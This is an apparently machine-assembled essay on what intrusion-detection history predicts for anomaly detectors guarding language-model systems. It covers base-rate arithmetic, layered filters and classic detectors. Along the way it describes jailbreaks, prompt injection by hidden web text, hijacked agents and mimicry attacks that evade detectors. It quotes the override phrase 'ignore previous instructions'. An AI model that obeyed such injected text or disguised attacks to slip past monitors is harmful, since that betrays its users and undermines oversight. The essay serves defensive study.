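# What the history of intrusion detection predicts for anomaly-based detection of AI attacks

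## Signature detection, anomaly detection and attacks on AI systems

Intrusion detection means watching a computer or network for signs of attack, and alerting a person or blocking the activity when they appear. It complements passwords and access controls, which do little to stop an intruder who has stolen a password or an employee who abuses a legitimate account. The two classic methods are signature detection, which flags events that match a stored description of a known attack, and anomaly detection, which flags events that depart far enough from a learned model of normal behaviour.

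Developers now use both methods to protect AI systems built on language models, and some vendors compare this work to network security. Truesdell (2025), in *To See AI Security’s Future, Look to Network Security’s Past*, likens a prompt filter to a network intrusion detector, with the prompt in place of the data packet. In network security, anomaly detection did well in research but found little use in practice, and the same could happen to anomaly detection for AI systems.

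### Audit trails and user profiles

The timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a chapter of a textbook on intrusion detection, begins with James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a technical report for a classified customer. The customer's machines already kept audit trails, records of who ran which job, when, and on which files, but accountants had shaped those records for billing. Anderson proposed using them for security, by working out a "normal" range for each user from past records and reporting whatever fell outside it. The main target was the masquerader, a person working under someone else's name and password. A masquerader looks like the legitimate user to the computer and can be detected only by a change in habits, such as odd hours, unusual volumes of data, or unfamiliar files.

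For each group of similar jobs, Anderson's test kept the mean and standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of quantities such as connection time and characters transferred. Any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean went into an exception report. Anderson put that cutoff at the five percent level, but for values that follow a bell curve it is nearer one percent. A second score compared a user's log-ons hour by hour on two days about twenty days apart and added up the squared differences. Five sample users scored 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107, and the last two would probably have gone into the report. Those two kept irregular hours, which might have been a sign of a masquerader or just the user's normal behavior.

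James P. Anderson Co. acknowledged limits to detection. A user who works at all hours has no abnormal hours to detect. An employee who copies two extra records, or prints Snoopy calendars on the office computer, does too little for any satisfactory statistical test to pick up. An intruder with full control of the machine can avoid the audit trail entirely.

Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, presented at a conference in 1986 and published in a journal in 1987. The design uses profiles, which are statistical descriptions of how a subject (such as a user) normally behaves towards an object (such as a file or program). A profile might track the number of failed log-ins, the time between two events or the processor time a program uses. Denning offered several ways to decide whether a new value is abnormal, including a fixed limit, Anderson's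 mean and standard deviation, and models of which event usually follows which. The research institute SRI built a prototype, IDES, with funding from the US Navy. *A Historical Perspective* describes it as the first system to combine statistical profiles with rules.

### One event, one rule and one profile

Rule-based detection came to use tools such as Snort, a free program that Roesch (1999), in *Snort*, described as small enough to run almost anywhere on a network. Snort reads each packet and compares it with a list of signatures. To write a new signature, an analyst runs the attack on a test network, records the traffic, finds a sequence of bytes unique to the attack and puts it into a rule. This can be quick. When details of an attack on Microsoft's web server appeared on a public mailing list, Snort rules for it followed within a few hours. *Rules Format*, a page in the manual for Suricata,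 a later tool of the same kind, divides a rule into an action, a header (protocol, addresses, ports and direction) and options, which hold the details to match.

An invented rule for a company's web server could look like this:

`alert http any any -> $WEB_SERVER any (msg:"Request for password file"; content:"etc/passwd";)`

*Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) gives as its example of a malicious pattern the string etc/passwd, which is the location of the list of accounts on a Linux machine. Suppose the company also keeps a profile of one accountant's account, which averages 40 requests an hour to the server, with a standard deviation of 10. One night at three o'clock, the account sends 95 requests in an hour, including one for etc/passwd.

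Both methods raise an alarm. The rule's alarm includes a label, "Request for password file", and the offending request, while the profile's alarm gives only a number, 95, which is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the intruder instead went for a sensitive file that no rule mentions, only the profile would catch it. A single request for etc/passwd at eleven in the morning, during the accountant's ordinary work, would trigger only the rule. The profile would also produce the same 5.5 alarm if the accountant were working overnight to close the year's books.

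A signature misses attacks that nobody has described yet, and sometimes a known attack in a new form. Roesch warned that a rule tuned too tightly to one part of a packet may overlook the same exploit when it appears elsewhere. But a signature's alarm identifies what it matched. An anomaly detector has some chance of catching a new attack, but its alarm shows only that something was unusual. The methods also differ in how testers measure their coverage. NIST, the US standards institute, pointed out in a 2003 bulletin that testers can measure a signature system's coverage by counting its signatures, while for other systems they have to find out which known attacks the method could detect.

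Machine learning has somewhat blurred the line between signature and anomaly detection. A classifier trained on labelled attacks can recognise variants that resemble them, and Rimmer and colleagues count this as misuse detection, their name for the signature approach. Such a classifier still depends on past attacks, whereas an anomaly detector in the strict sense learns only from harmless events.

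### Counting hits and false alarms

Most detectors give each event a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. In a hypothetical example, one detector runs at two thresholds on the same 1,000 events, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless.

| Threshold | Alarms on the 100 attacks | Alarms on the 900 harmless events | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
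| Low | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| High | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless events that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, so at the low threshold it is 90 out of 135. An operating point is a threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces. Moving from the low threshold to the high one results in 36 fewer false alarms but 30 more missed attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does and on who has to read the alarms. The base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is 10 percent in this example. In most real systems it is far lower, which makes precision lower even if the TPR and FPR stay the same.

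Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless event; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low FPR. Suppose all 100 attacks score above 855 of the 900 harmless events but below the remaining 45. The AUROC is 855/900, or 0.95, yet at any threshold strict enough to hold the FPR to 1 percent, the detector catches no attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found milder cases of this in real jailbreak detectors, which had a high AUROC but a low TPR against particular families of attack.

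They also explain how to choose a threshold without any examples of attacks. One runs the detector on a collection of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of the scores, say 5 percent, lies above it. Because the FPR depends on the traffic as well as the detector, that share holds only for traffic like the collection. In one of their tests, a detector set to flag 5 percent of a curated set of instructions flagged 23.6 percent of harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

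### Three things to detect in AI systems

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a library's chatbot might be trained not to give away the endings of detective novels. A reader could get around this by asking for a short play in which two librarians argue about who the murderer was, if the chatbot then writes a play that reveals the answer.

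In a prompt injection, content that a model reads contains instructions that turn the model against its user or operator. For example, a hotel's web page might include white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to rank the hotel first. A traveller who asked the assistant for a fair comparison would never see that text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) traces the weakness to the design of language models, which take in trusted commands and untrusted data as one body of text, whereas conventional software keeps them apart. Retrieved documents, tool outputs and other companies' services can all carry an injection.

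Anomalous behaviour is a concern with agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a calendar, a browser or an e-mail account. An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its tool calls and their results in one task. An agent that books meeting rooms normally checks a calendar, reserves a room and sends an invitation. If it instead reads the whole staff directory and sends 40 e-mails, the trajectory is as ambiguous as the accountant's 95 requests. An injection may have redirected the agent, it may be stuck in a loop, or somebody may have asked it to invite the entire department.

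Prompt filters already show a version of intrusion detection's old trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes open-source tools that search prompts for known attack phrases. These tools are fast and precise on the wording their rules cover, but they miss paraphrased attacks. Trained classifiers handle paraphrase better but raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows why in a simple detector based on word frequencies. The words that raised its scores included "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden", and terms for overriding instructions also appeared in 22.7 percent of a set of 872 harmless but difficult prompts. A request for help writing a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) that would resist manipulation received an injection probability of 0.85.

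### From shape to content

A designer also has to decide what the detector measures. A shape feature is a statistic that a program can compute without interpreting what a text or an action says, such as its length, its character frequencies, or the order and timing of calls. A content feature represents what the text or action means. Network security makes a similar distinction between deep packet inspection, which reads the data inside packets, and flow monitoring, which keeps only a summary of each connection, such as the two addresses, the packet counts and the arrival times. Rimmer and colleagues note that flow records leave out the content, work on encrypted traffic, take up much less space and suit anomaly detection. Shape features are attractive for similar reasons to anyone who wants to monitor a language model with few resources or without reading users' conversations.

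Prompt length is among the simplest features a detector can use, and sets of surface counts are only slightly more complex. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), which concerns AI-written text rather than attacks, uses 27 such features, including sentence and word lengths and the rates of punctuation, digits and capital letters, to estimate how well a detector can perform without using the meaning of the text. In some of the datasets, the AI-written text could be identified by formatting left over from how the documents were collected, which would be useless elsewhere.

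Perplexity comes next. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives each token the probability p in view of the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p over all tokens).

A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model predicted as poorly, on average, as if it had been choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens at every step. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent prose, so the measure is well suited to detecting jailbreaks in which an algorithm called GCG searches for a string of characters to attach to a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) cites a finding by Alon and Kamfonas that nearly 90 percent of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. The reader who wanted the librarians' play wrote ordinary English, so perplexity would not flag the request. The measure draws on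 a model's knowledge of language, but it reduces the text to a single number that doesn't indicate what the text asks for.

A detector that uses word frequencies may respond to the form of a text rather than its content. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a detector that scores a model's answers by their words. None of its 50 strongest signs of a successful jailbreak referred to harm, and about a third were stock phrases of instruction such as "here are" and "start by". The detector had learned to spot the style of a how-to guide, which harmless texts such as recipes share.

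Something similar can happen with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. *PsychoPass* (2026) treats a conversation as a path through this space, with one step per turn, and tests whether the path's geometry reveals an attack. On 7,525 conversations, the number of turns outweighed every geometric feature. When that number was removed, the length of the path took its place, and because path length grows with the number of turns, detection still depended largely on how long the conversation was.

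Language models that read the text and judge it are at the far end of the scale. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes one such system, SelfDefend, in which a second model only classifies the input to the first. This can catch attacks that simpler filters miss, but it adds a delay. Other detectors, including those that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, look for meaning in the activity that a prompt sets off inside the protected model.

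### Four predictions

If detectors of AI attacks follow the path of anomaly-based intrusion detection, four things should show in the evidence.

1. False alarms will set the limit. How many attacks a detector catches in use will depend on the FPR that its operators can bear, and a high AUROC will be poor guidance. Detectors that kept a high TPR on real traffic at an FPR well under 1 percent would count against this.

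2. Attackers will imitate normal inputs. A mimicry attack is one that its author has rewritten to look normal to the detector while keeping its effect, and an adaptive attacker designs the attack with the particular defence in mind. Shape features should suffer most, because an attacker can often change the form of a request and leave its meaning alone. The prediction fails if disguise regularly costs attacks their effect.

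3. Detectors will decay as use changes. Concept drift is change over time in harmless or hostile behaviour that makes a trained detector less accurate. New users, new tasks and new models all alter what is normal. A detector that held its operating point for a year or more without retraining would be evidence on the other side.

4. Operators will stop attending to alarms. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention among people who receive too many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. Here the thing to measure is what people do with the alarms they get, and the prediction is wrong if they go on investigating carefully as the false ones pile up.

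## Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The first of the four predictions, that false alarms will be the limiting factor, follows from simple arithmetic. When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches every attack and flags only one in a hundred harmless events.

### From the base rate to precision

Let b stand for the base rate. Out of N events, bN are attacks, and the detector raises an alarm on b × TPR × N of them. The other (1 − b)N events are harmless, and it raises an alarm on (1 − b) × FPR × N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

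precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR).

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which here converts the probability of an alarm given an attack (the TPR) into the probability of an attack given an alarm (the precision). The relation is easier to read as odds:

real alarms : false alarms = b/(1 − b) × TPR/FPR.

An alarm multiplies the prior odds of an attack by the true positive rate (TPR) divided by the false positive rate (FPR). Raising the TPR from 70 percent to the maximum of 100 percent raises the odds after an alarm by only 43 percent, while cutting the FPR to a tenth raises them tenfold.

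*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to introduce the problem. The test is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

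For a detector that catches 90 percent of attacks, the formula gives these values of precision:

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 47% |

As a rule of thumb, about half the alarms are real when the FPR is equal to the base rate.

### A million audit records a day

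Axelsson, who had published an earlier version of the argument in 1999, applied it to an imaginary computer site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Such a site could produce a million audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 intrusion records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

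If ten records make up one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets about one false alarm a day. A detector that caught both intrusions would then have a precision of about 66 percent, and one with a TPR of 70 percent would reach 58 percent. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and precision is at best 2 percent. At an FPR of 1 percent, which would look respectable in many laboratory tests, the officer gets 1,000 false alarms a day for the same two intrusions.

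Axelsson wanted at least half of the alarms to be real, and suspected from research on power stations and factories that operators would lose trust in the detector even then. By the rule of thumb, a detector with a TPR of 70 percent reaches one half only if its FPR is at most 1.4 in 100,000. The two intrusions a day are a guess, but the FPR would have to be very low even if the guess were fairly far off. With ten times as many intrusions, the FPR could be ten times higher, or about 1 in 7,000.

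Few detectors of the time came close to the target FPR. Axelsson found only one suitable study of anomaly detectors, from 1993, and their FPRs were at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors in a large US military evaluation did no better, but the best came near the target, as did two methods that had learned the sequences of requests programs make to the operating system. For systems whose FPR was ten to a thousand times too high, roughly one alarm in ten to one in a thousand would have been real. Axelsson also conceded that the example fits sudden attacks better than masqueraders, who may leave traces in far more than ten records.

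### Injected instructions on the web

Researchers have now measured a base rate for prompt injection, at least for web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their sample held 1.2 billion URLs from 24.8 million hosts. They collected phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", and varied the wording to get a list of 3,963 phrases. Searching for these phrases produced 27,860 matches.

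A match could also be a tutorial, a news story or a piece of sample code, so they grouped similar matches, inspected samples, and reviewed the unresolved ones individually. They counted a match as an injection if its text worked as an instruction to an AI system, rather than quoting or explaining one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million.

Suppose a detector read all 1.2 billion pages, caught every one of these injections and had an FPR of 1 percent. It would raise about 12 million false alarms, and its precision would be about 0.08 percent, or one real alarm in 1,240. Checking them at one minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would need an FPR of about 8 in a million, slightly stricter than Axelsson's requirement.

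The keyword search, a form of signature detection, came close to that. It matched 20,350 pages, so roughly 10,700 harmless pages matched, or 9 in a million. About 43 percent of the individual matches were real. This figure is somewhat generous, because Khodayari and colleagues counted every match in an HTTP header (technical information that a server sends ahead of a page) as real. Without the header injections, about 30 percent of the matches were real. The search's TPR is unknown, since nobody knows how many injections contain none of its 3,963 phrases.

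Signatures also work better when attacks repeat the same text. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 confirmed injections, which followed only 363 templates. Of these, 54 templates covered 95 percent of cases. The most common, used 3,504 times, was a command to the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Injections as a whole are probably more varied, because these were found by searching for known phrases.

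The rate of 8 in a million is a lower bound, because the search missed injections in images, most injections in languages other than English, and any that their authors disguised or phrased in a new way. Common Crawl also leaves out much of the content behind log-ins, and a hostile site can show the injection to AI agents while serving the crawler a clean page.

Agents don't visit pages at random, so the rate they encounter is also different. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains and more common on obscure ones, though job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among some of the popular domains. An agent that screens job applications may encounter many more injections than one that reads the news. But many of the injections are no threat to the user. Thousands were attempts by site owners to keep AI companies from reusing their content, or to unmask bots. In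 the Common Crawl sample, 45 percent of the injections were in headers, which an agent never sees if it reads only a page's text. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections tried to extract secrets. A detector meant to catch only the dangerous ones would face a much lower base rate than 8 in a million.

The threat may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. If all injections had risen that much, the imagined detector's precision would rise from 0.08 to 0.11 percent.

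### Scoring sessions instead of single events

One reply to Axelsson is that the base rate depends on what counts as an event. Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, point out that the same traffic has a different base rate when a detector judges packets than when it judges connections. Perhaps a detector should judge a session, or an account over a month, because a larger share of those will contain an attack.

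Larger units also give the detector more chances to err. Suppose an agent's sessions have 50 actions each, and one session in 1,000 is an attack containing ten hostile actions. The detector has a 50 percent chance of flagging each hostile action and a 1 percent chance of flagging each harmless one. If it judges each action separately, about 1 percent of its alarms are real. If a single alarm is enough to flag a session, 39 percent of harmless sessions get flagged, and only 0.25 percent of flagged sessions are attacks. If flagging a session takes three alarms, only 1.4 percent of harmless sessions get flagged, along with about 95 percent of attacks, and the share of flagged sessions that are attacks rises to 6 percent.

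The gain comes from combining evidence, so it depends on the attack leaving several traces. A hijacked agent that does its damage in one money transfer never triggers the third alarm. The 1.4 percent figure also holds only if false alarms occur at random, but a user with odd habits will trigger them repeatedly.

Waiting for more evidence also gives an intruder more time to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this tradeoff as an optimization problem and derives how long an operator should wait before acting on an alarm. In its simulations, a simplified version of the best waiting rule did better than two common policies: acting on the probability given by Bayes' theorem and acting after a fixed number of alarms.

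Tests on AI agents suggest that scoring whole sessions doesn't remove the problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) scored recorded sessions with a detector that used the names of the tools called and features such as the session's length. Its AUROC was 0.879. They set the threshold to catch 80 percent of the attacks in the training data and calculated the precision if 2 percent of sessions were attacks. It was 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alarms for every real one, and ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

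An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that a session is an attack by only about four. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, its precision would be about 80 percent. Abbasi and colleagues found that in eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied this share.

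### Services under frequent attack

Another reply is that some services have a high base rate of attacks. A public chatbot that people try to jailbreak all day receives a higher share of attacks than a program that reads random web pages. By the figures in *PIDS-Bench*, the precision of its best fine-tuned injection detector at a fixed threshold would be 89 percent if one input in ten were an injection, 43 percent at one in 100 and 7 percent at one in 1,000. In each case, an alarm multiplies the odds that an input is an injection by about 75. That is enough where attacks are common, but on the web pages in Khodayari and colleagues' sample, the detector's precision would be about 0.06 percent.

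The reply is sound where the base rate really is high, but an operator has to know that it is. Gu and colleagues suggest working backwards from the share of all events that raise an alarm:

b = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This works only if the FPR in use matches the FPR in testing. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector to an FPR of 5 percent, but its FPR rose to 23.6 percent on prompts from real chatbot users. An operator who trusted the 5 percent figure and assumed a TPR of 90 percent would conclude that 22 percent of those prompts were attacks, when all of them were harmless.

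Attackers can also change the base rate by attacking more or less often. A threshold that an operator chose during a wave of attacks will produce mostly false alarms once the wave has passed.

### Detectors in sequence

A more promising approach is to run detectors in sequence and raise an alarm only if every one flags the input. A fast first stage checks everything, and a slower, more accurate second stage checks only what the first flagged. Suppose the first stage has a TPR of 95 percent and an FPR of 5 percent, and the second has a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 0.1 percent. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, giving a combined TPR of 85.5 percent and a combined FPR of 5 in 100,000.

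On the 1.2 billion web pages, the first stage would pass on about 9,200 of the 9,676 pages with injections, along with 60 million harmless ones. The second stage would keep about 8,300 of the pages with injections and 60,000 of the harmless ones. Precision would be 12 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if the second stage read every page alone. The two stages together would miss about 1,400 pages with injections, because an attack has to get past only one of them.

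These figures depend heavily on independence. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often both fail on the same input. It holds for any two yes-or-no events, so it also covers false alarms. If the two FPRs are f₁ and f₂ and the correlation between the false alarms is r, then

joint FPR = f₁f₂ + r × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂)).

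When r is zero, the joint FPR is just the product of the stages' individual FPRs. In the example, a correlation of just 0.01 more than doubles the joint FPR, which lowers precision from 12 to about 5 percent if the combined TPR stays the same. At 0.1, precision is 0.9 percent, and the first stage does almost nothing except reduce computation.

Detectors' errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. A tutorial that quotes an injection contains the phrases that trigger a keyword filter, and a classifier trained on real injections may flag it too. Harmless inputs of this kind are hard for almost any detector to classify correctly. Detectors that share training data or derive from the same language model are also likely to share blind spots.

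Most direct measurements of how detectors' errors overlap cover missed attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that examine an agent's proposed actions before they run. Pairs of language-model judges missed the same dangerous actions much more often than they would if their errors were independent. The errors of a judge and a set of fixed text-matching rules were close to independent, at least on the pooled data and with no attacker adapting to them. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the correlation between jailbreak defences arose because harmful responses were easier to elicit for some requests than for others, whatever the defence. Neither result shows how often two detectors raise a false alarm on the same harmless input. But they suggest pairing detectors of different kinds, and measuring the combination on harmless traffic before relying on the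 product of their false-alarm rates.

Many systems block an input if any one of several layers flags it. This catches more attacks, but the layers' false alarms add up. In the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the layers together blocked even more harmless requests than would be expected from measuring each layer separately.

### Measures that include base rate and cost

Low precision is tolerable if false alarms are cheap and missed attacks are expensive. *A decision analysis method for evaluating computer intrusion detection systems* argues on these lines that a detector's value depends on the costs of wrong decisions and the hostility of its surroundings, as well as on the TPRs and FPRs it can achieve. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, bring this and several other measures into one scheme. If correct decisions cost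 nothing, the expected cost per event is

(1 − b) × FPR × cost of a false alarm + b × (1 − TPR) × cost of a missed attack.

An operator can choose the threshold that makes this sum smallest. Ignoring the detector altogether costs b times the cost of a missed attack, so the detector is worth using only if

TPR/FPR > (1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack).

At Axelsson's site, a detector that catches 70 percent of intrusions and flags 1 percent of benign events is worth using only if a missed intrusion does more than about 700 times as much harm as a false alarm. As intrusions become rarer, the best alarm threshold becomes stricter, until the best choice is to raise no alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues conclude that the operator of such a detector should hire more people or find a better detector.

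For AI systems, how much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. The imagined web detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent needs a ratio of about 1,240 to one. That may be acceptable if the agent just skips the page and reads another, but it is much less likely to be if a person has to review each alarm.

Gu and colleagues object that such costs are subjective, and that the cost of one more false alarm changes as the total grows. The conference version of their work, *Measuring intrusion detection capability* (2006), proposes a measure without costs. It is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an event is an attack, measured as entropy, that the detector's output removes. It is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and both error rates at 10 percent, the measure is 0.14. Cutting the miss rate to 1 percent raises it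 to 0.18, while cutting the FPR to 1 percent instead raises it to 0.31.

A low FPR thus raises a detector's score on this measure, but a detector that few operators would want can still score higher than its rival. Gu and colleagues compared PAYL, an anomaly detector that examines byte frequencies in packets, with the signature tool Snort, on web attacks generated partly with a program designed to evade Snort. PAYL caught 10.6 percent of the attack packets and Snort caught 1.2 percent. PAYL's FPR was 0.07 percent, about a thousand times Snort's. PAYL scored 0.033 on the measure and Snort scored 0.008, but Bayes' theorem implies that only about one in 650 of PAYL's alarms was real, compared with about one in seven of Snort's.

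Cárdenas and colleagues prefer to show the trade-off directly by plotting the TPR against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. An operator can then see what share of attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable precision, and how quickly that share falls if attacks are rarer than expected. They also calculate a worst case, in which the attacker strikes less often than the operator assumed, evades the detector some of the time, and sends harmless traffic designed to set off alarms.

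## Laboratory tests of anomaly-based intrusion detectors

In the 1990s and 2000s, several research groups built anomaly detectors whose false-positive rates looked low enough to be useful. One group reported catching every attack in its test while flagging about one harmless request in 5,000. Three of these detectors show how the methods work and why good laboratory scores poorly predicted performance elsewhere.

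### Sequences of system calls

A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, send data or start another program. The program's code largely fixes the order of these calls, so an intruder who takes over the program may disturb that order. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tested this idea in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail on Unix machines. They based the idea on the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own proteins from foreign ones.

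The original version of the method stores pairs of calls, recording which calls have appeared one place after a given call, two places after it, and so on. The later version, which became known as stide, slides a fixed-length window along the record of normal runs and stores every distinct sequence. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) used windows of ten calls.

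Suppose a program's only normal run is read, read, write, read, write, write. With a window of three calls, stide stores four sequences: read-read-write, read-write-read, write-read-write and read-write-write. The pair version notes, for example, that a read can come one or two places after another read. Two new runs then give these results:

| New run | Unseen windows | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
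| read, read, read, write, write, write | 2 of 4 | 0 of 9 |
| read, read, write, fork, write, write | 3 of 4 | 4 of 9 |

The first run is a harmless variation. Only stide flags it, because its training data never included three reads or three writes in a row. In the second run, an intruder has made the program start a new process with "fork", and both versions react strongly.

*Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007) compared the whole-window and pair versions on records from a name server, a machine that translates internet names into addresses. With a window of six calls, whole windows produced about nine false alarms a day and pairs produced one every four days. The whole-window version raised a false alarm on fewer than four calls in 100,000, but the server made roughly 250,000 calls a day. Pairs raise fewer false alarms because they accept millions of sequences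 that never occurred in training, which also makes them less sensitive to some attacks.

Forrest and colleagues trained the pair version on 112 artificial e-mails, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs at a window of six. They ran three successful attacks on sendmail and one on a printing program. All four produced pairs not seen in training, which made up between 0.3 and 4.2 percent of the pairs checked. Other programs, such as those that list or transfer files, differed from sendmail by about 5 to 32 percent.

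An ordinary fault could score as more anomalous than an attack. When two accounts forwarded their mail to each other in an endless loop, 1.8 percent of the system-call pairs were missing from the database of normal behavior, six times the share in the least visible attack. The experiment also gave no false-positive rate for real mail. Forrest and colleagues had added any mismatches from normal messages to the database, which partly explains why sendmail's normal score was zero. They expected their method to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account, the masquerader whom Anderson had wanted to catch in 1980.

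### Length, characters and structure in web requests

*Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks* (Kruegel and Vigna, 2003) describes a detector that is the closest precursor to shape features for prompts. It examines the parameters that a browser sends to a program on a web server. In the invented request `/hotels?city=Leeds&nights=3`, the program is "hotels" and the parameters are "city" and "nights". The detector learns a separate profile for each program and parameter from the program's first 1,000 requests.

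Its length test uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, whatever the shape of its distribution. The test gives a parameter value the score

p = variance / (length − mean)².

If a parameter has a mean length of 20 characters and a variance of 25, a value of 120 characters gets a score of 25/100², or 0.0025. A value of 30 characters gets 0.25, although it would be well outside the usual range if lengths followed a bell curve. Kruegel and Vigna chose this loose bound so that only obvious outliers would look suspicious. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, later applied the test to file names and other details in system calls. They treated only values longer than the mean as suspicious, so an attacker couldn't improve the score by padding a value.

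A second test counts how often each character occurs and sorts the frequencies from highest to lowest, ignoring which character is which. The word "passwd" gives 0.33 for the repeated letter and 0.17 for each of the other four. In ordinary values the frequencies fall gradually. Padding made of one repeated character produces a sharp peak, and random bytes produce an almost flat line. An attacker can evade a signature by swapping every letter for another, but the sorted frequencies stay the same.

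The structural test learns a simple grammar from the training values and rejects any value that the grammar couldn't produce. It can catch the repeated dots and slashes in `../../etc/passwd`, an attempt to get out of the web server's folder and reach the list of accounts. Three more tests check whether a value belongs to a short fixed list, whether the usual parameters are present, and whether they come in the usual order. The detector multiplies 1 − p for each test by a weight and adds up the results. It raises an alarm if the total is more than 10 percent above the highest total in training.

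Kruegel and Vigna ran the detector on logs from Google and two universities, treating every alarm as false:

| Web server | Requests checked | Alarms | FPR | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 490,704 | 206 | 0.042% | 4,944 |
| UC Santa Barbara | 4,617 | 3 | 0.065% | 0.01 |
| TU Vienna | 713,500 | 151 | 0.021% | 1.9 |

Google's false positive rate was only twice Vienna's, but because Google had far more traffic, it had almost 5,000 alarms a day to Vienna's two. The Google figure is extrapolated from a log that covered a single hour. Kruegel and Vigna thought that one or two full-time employees could look through that many alarms.

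They then added eleven published exploits to the Vienna data. Vienna's server software was immune to the Code Red worm, a program that spread by itself through Microsoft web servers, so they tested the worm on a separate Microsoft server, with training data they had made by hand. The detector caught all twelve attacks without any adjustment, though no single test caught them all. Three of the exploits had normal-looking characters and structure, and the detector caught them because the parameter normally took only a few fixed values.

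Almost half of Google's false alarms came from the search box, where people had typed unusual character sets or pasted very long web addresses. A chatbot prompt is more like a search string than the number of nights in a hotel booking, because its author can write almost anything at any length. The length test is therefore much less useful for prompts than for most web parameters.

### Byte frequencies in packets

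PAYL, the detector that Gu and colleagues compared with Snort, examines the data inside network packets. In *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, Wang and Stolfo had it learn how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal traffic. It keeps a separate profile for each service and packet length, because a web request and an encrypted log-in contain very different bytes. Each profile consists of the mean and standard deviation of each byte value's frequency.

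PAYL then measures how far a new packet is from the profile:

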